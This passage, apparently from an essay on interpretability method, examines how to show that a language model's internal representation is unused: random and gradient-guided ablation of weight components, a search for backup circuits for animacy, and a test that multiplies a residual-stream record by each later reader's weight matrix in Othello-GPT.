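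Larger sets have too many combinations to test them all. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) divides a model's weights into small components and requires that those rated unimportant can be ablated in any combination without changing the output. The method tests this by sampling some combinations at random and using gradient ascent to look for the most damaging ones. This makes the critic's objection testable but doesn't remove it. If each component's strength is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the chance that three particular copies all fall below 0.1 is one in a thousand, and for ten copies it is one in ten billion. Gradient ascent may not help, because weakening one of several sufficient copies doesn't change the output.

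*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a suitably limited claim about backups. The study located the connections that four language models use to determine whether the next noun should refer to something animate. It then removed them and searched the rest of each network for a replacement. The best replacement reproduced less than 0.05% of the normal preference. The paper acknowledges that finding a backup might require a different search objective, different data or a much larger set of connections. The search also could not have found a backup that shared essential connections with the original circuit, because those connections had been removed. In the Llama model, that circuit had 42,230 connections.

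"No backup found within these limits" is a weaker claim than "unused", as a critic may say, but one counterexample within those limits could refute it. The suggestion that there is some unspecified backup predicts no particular result. It gains weight only when someone names a candidate or has independent evidence of redundancy, such as a colour that becomes readable again in later layers.

There is also a way to avoid searching through combinations of backups. A record in the residual stream can affect the output only if a later component or the final matrix reads it. After layer 5 of Othello-GPT, there are 24 heads and 3 MLPs that could do so. Their first step, after normalisation, is to multiply the stream by a matrix of weights. If r is the part of the stream that holds the record and W is one of these matrices, the record contributes

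W · r

to the result. (Removing r can also change the normalisation slightly.) If this product is zero for every reader, the record has no way to influence the output, whatever backups the network has. A second copy can't hide the contribution at this stage, because the copies are still being added. Redundancy can hide it only later, for example when a neuron has already reached its maximum.

In a trained network the products will rarely be exactly zero, so the experimenter must judge whether they are too small to matter. Large products don't prove use, because later steps may discard or cancel them. The method can therefore support the claim that a representation is unused without a complete list of backups, but only when the contributions to all readers are negligible.

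It is harder to extend the conclusion beyond the tested inputs. Even if later components don't use a record in 2,000 middle-game positions, they might use it in rare endgames or on boards that legal play can't reach. Although the weights are fixed, the size of r and each neuron's response change with the input. Yetman also doesn't claim that the four conditions for a representation are necessary, so showing that a state plays no causal role in the tested behaviour wouldn't prove that it represents nothing.
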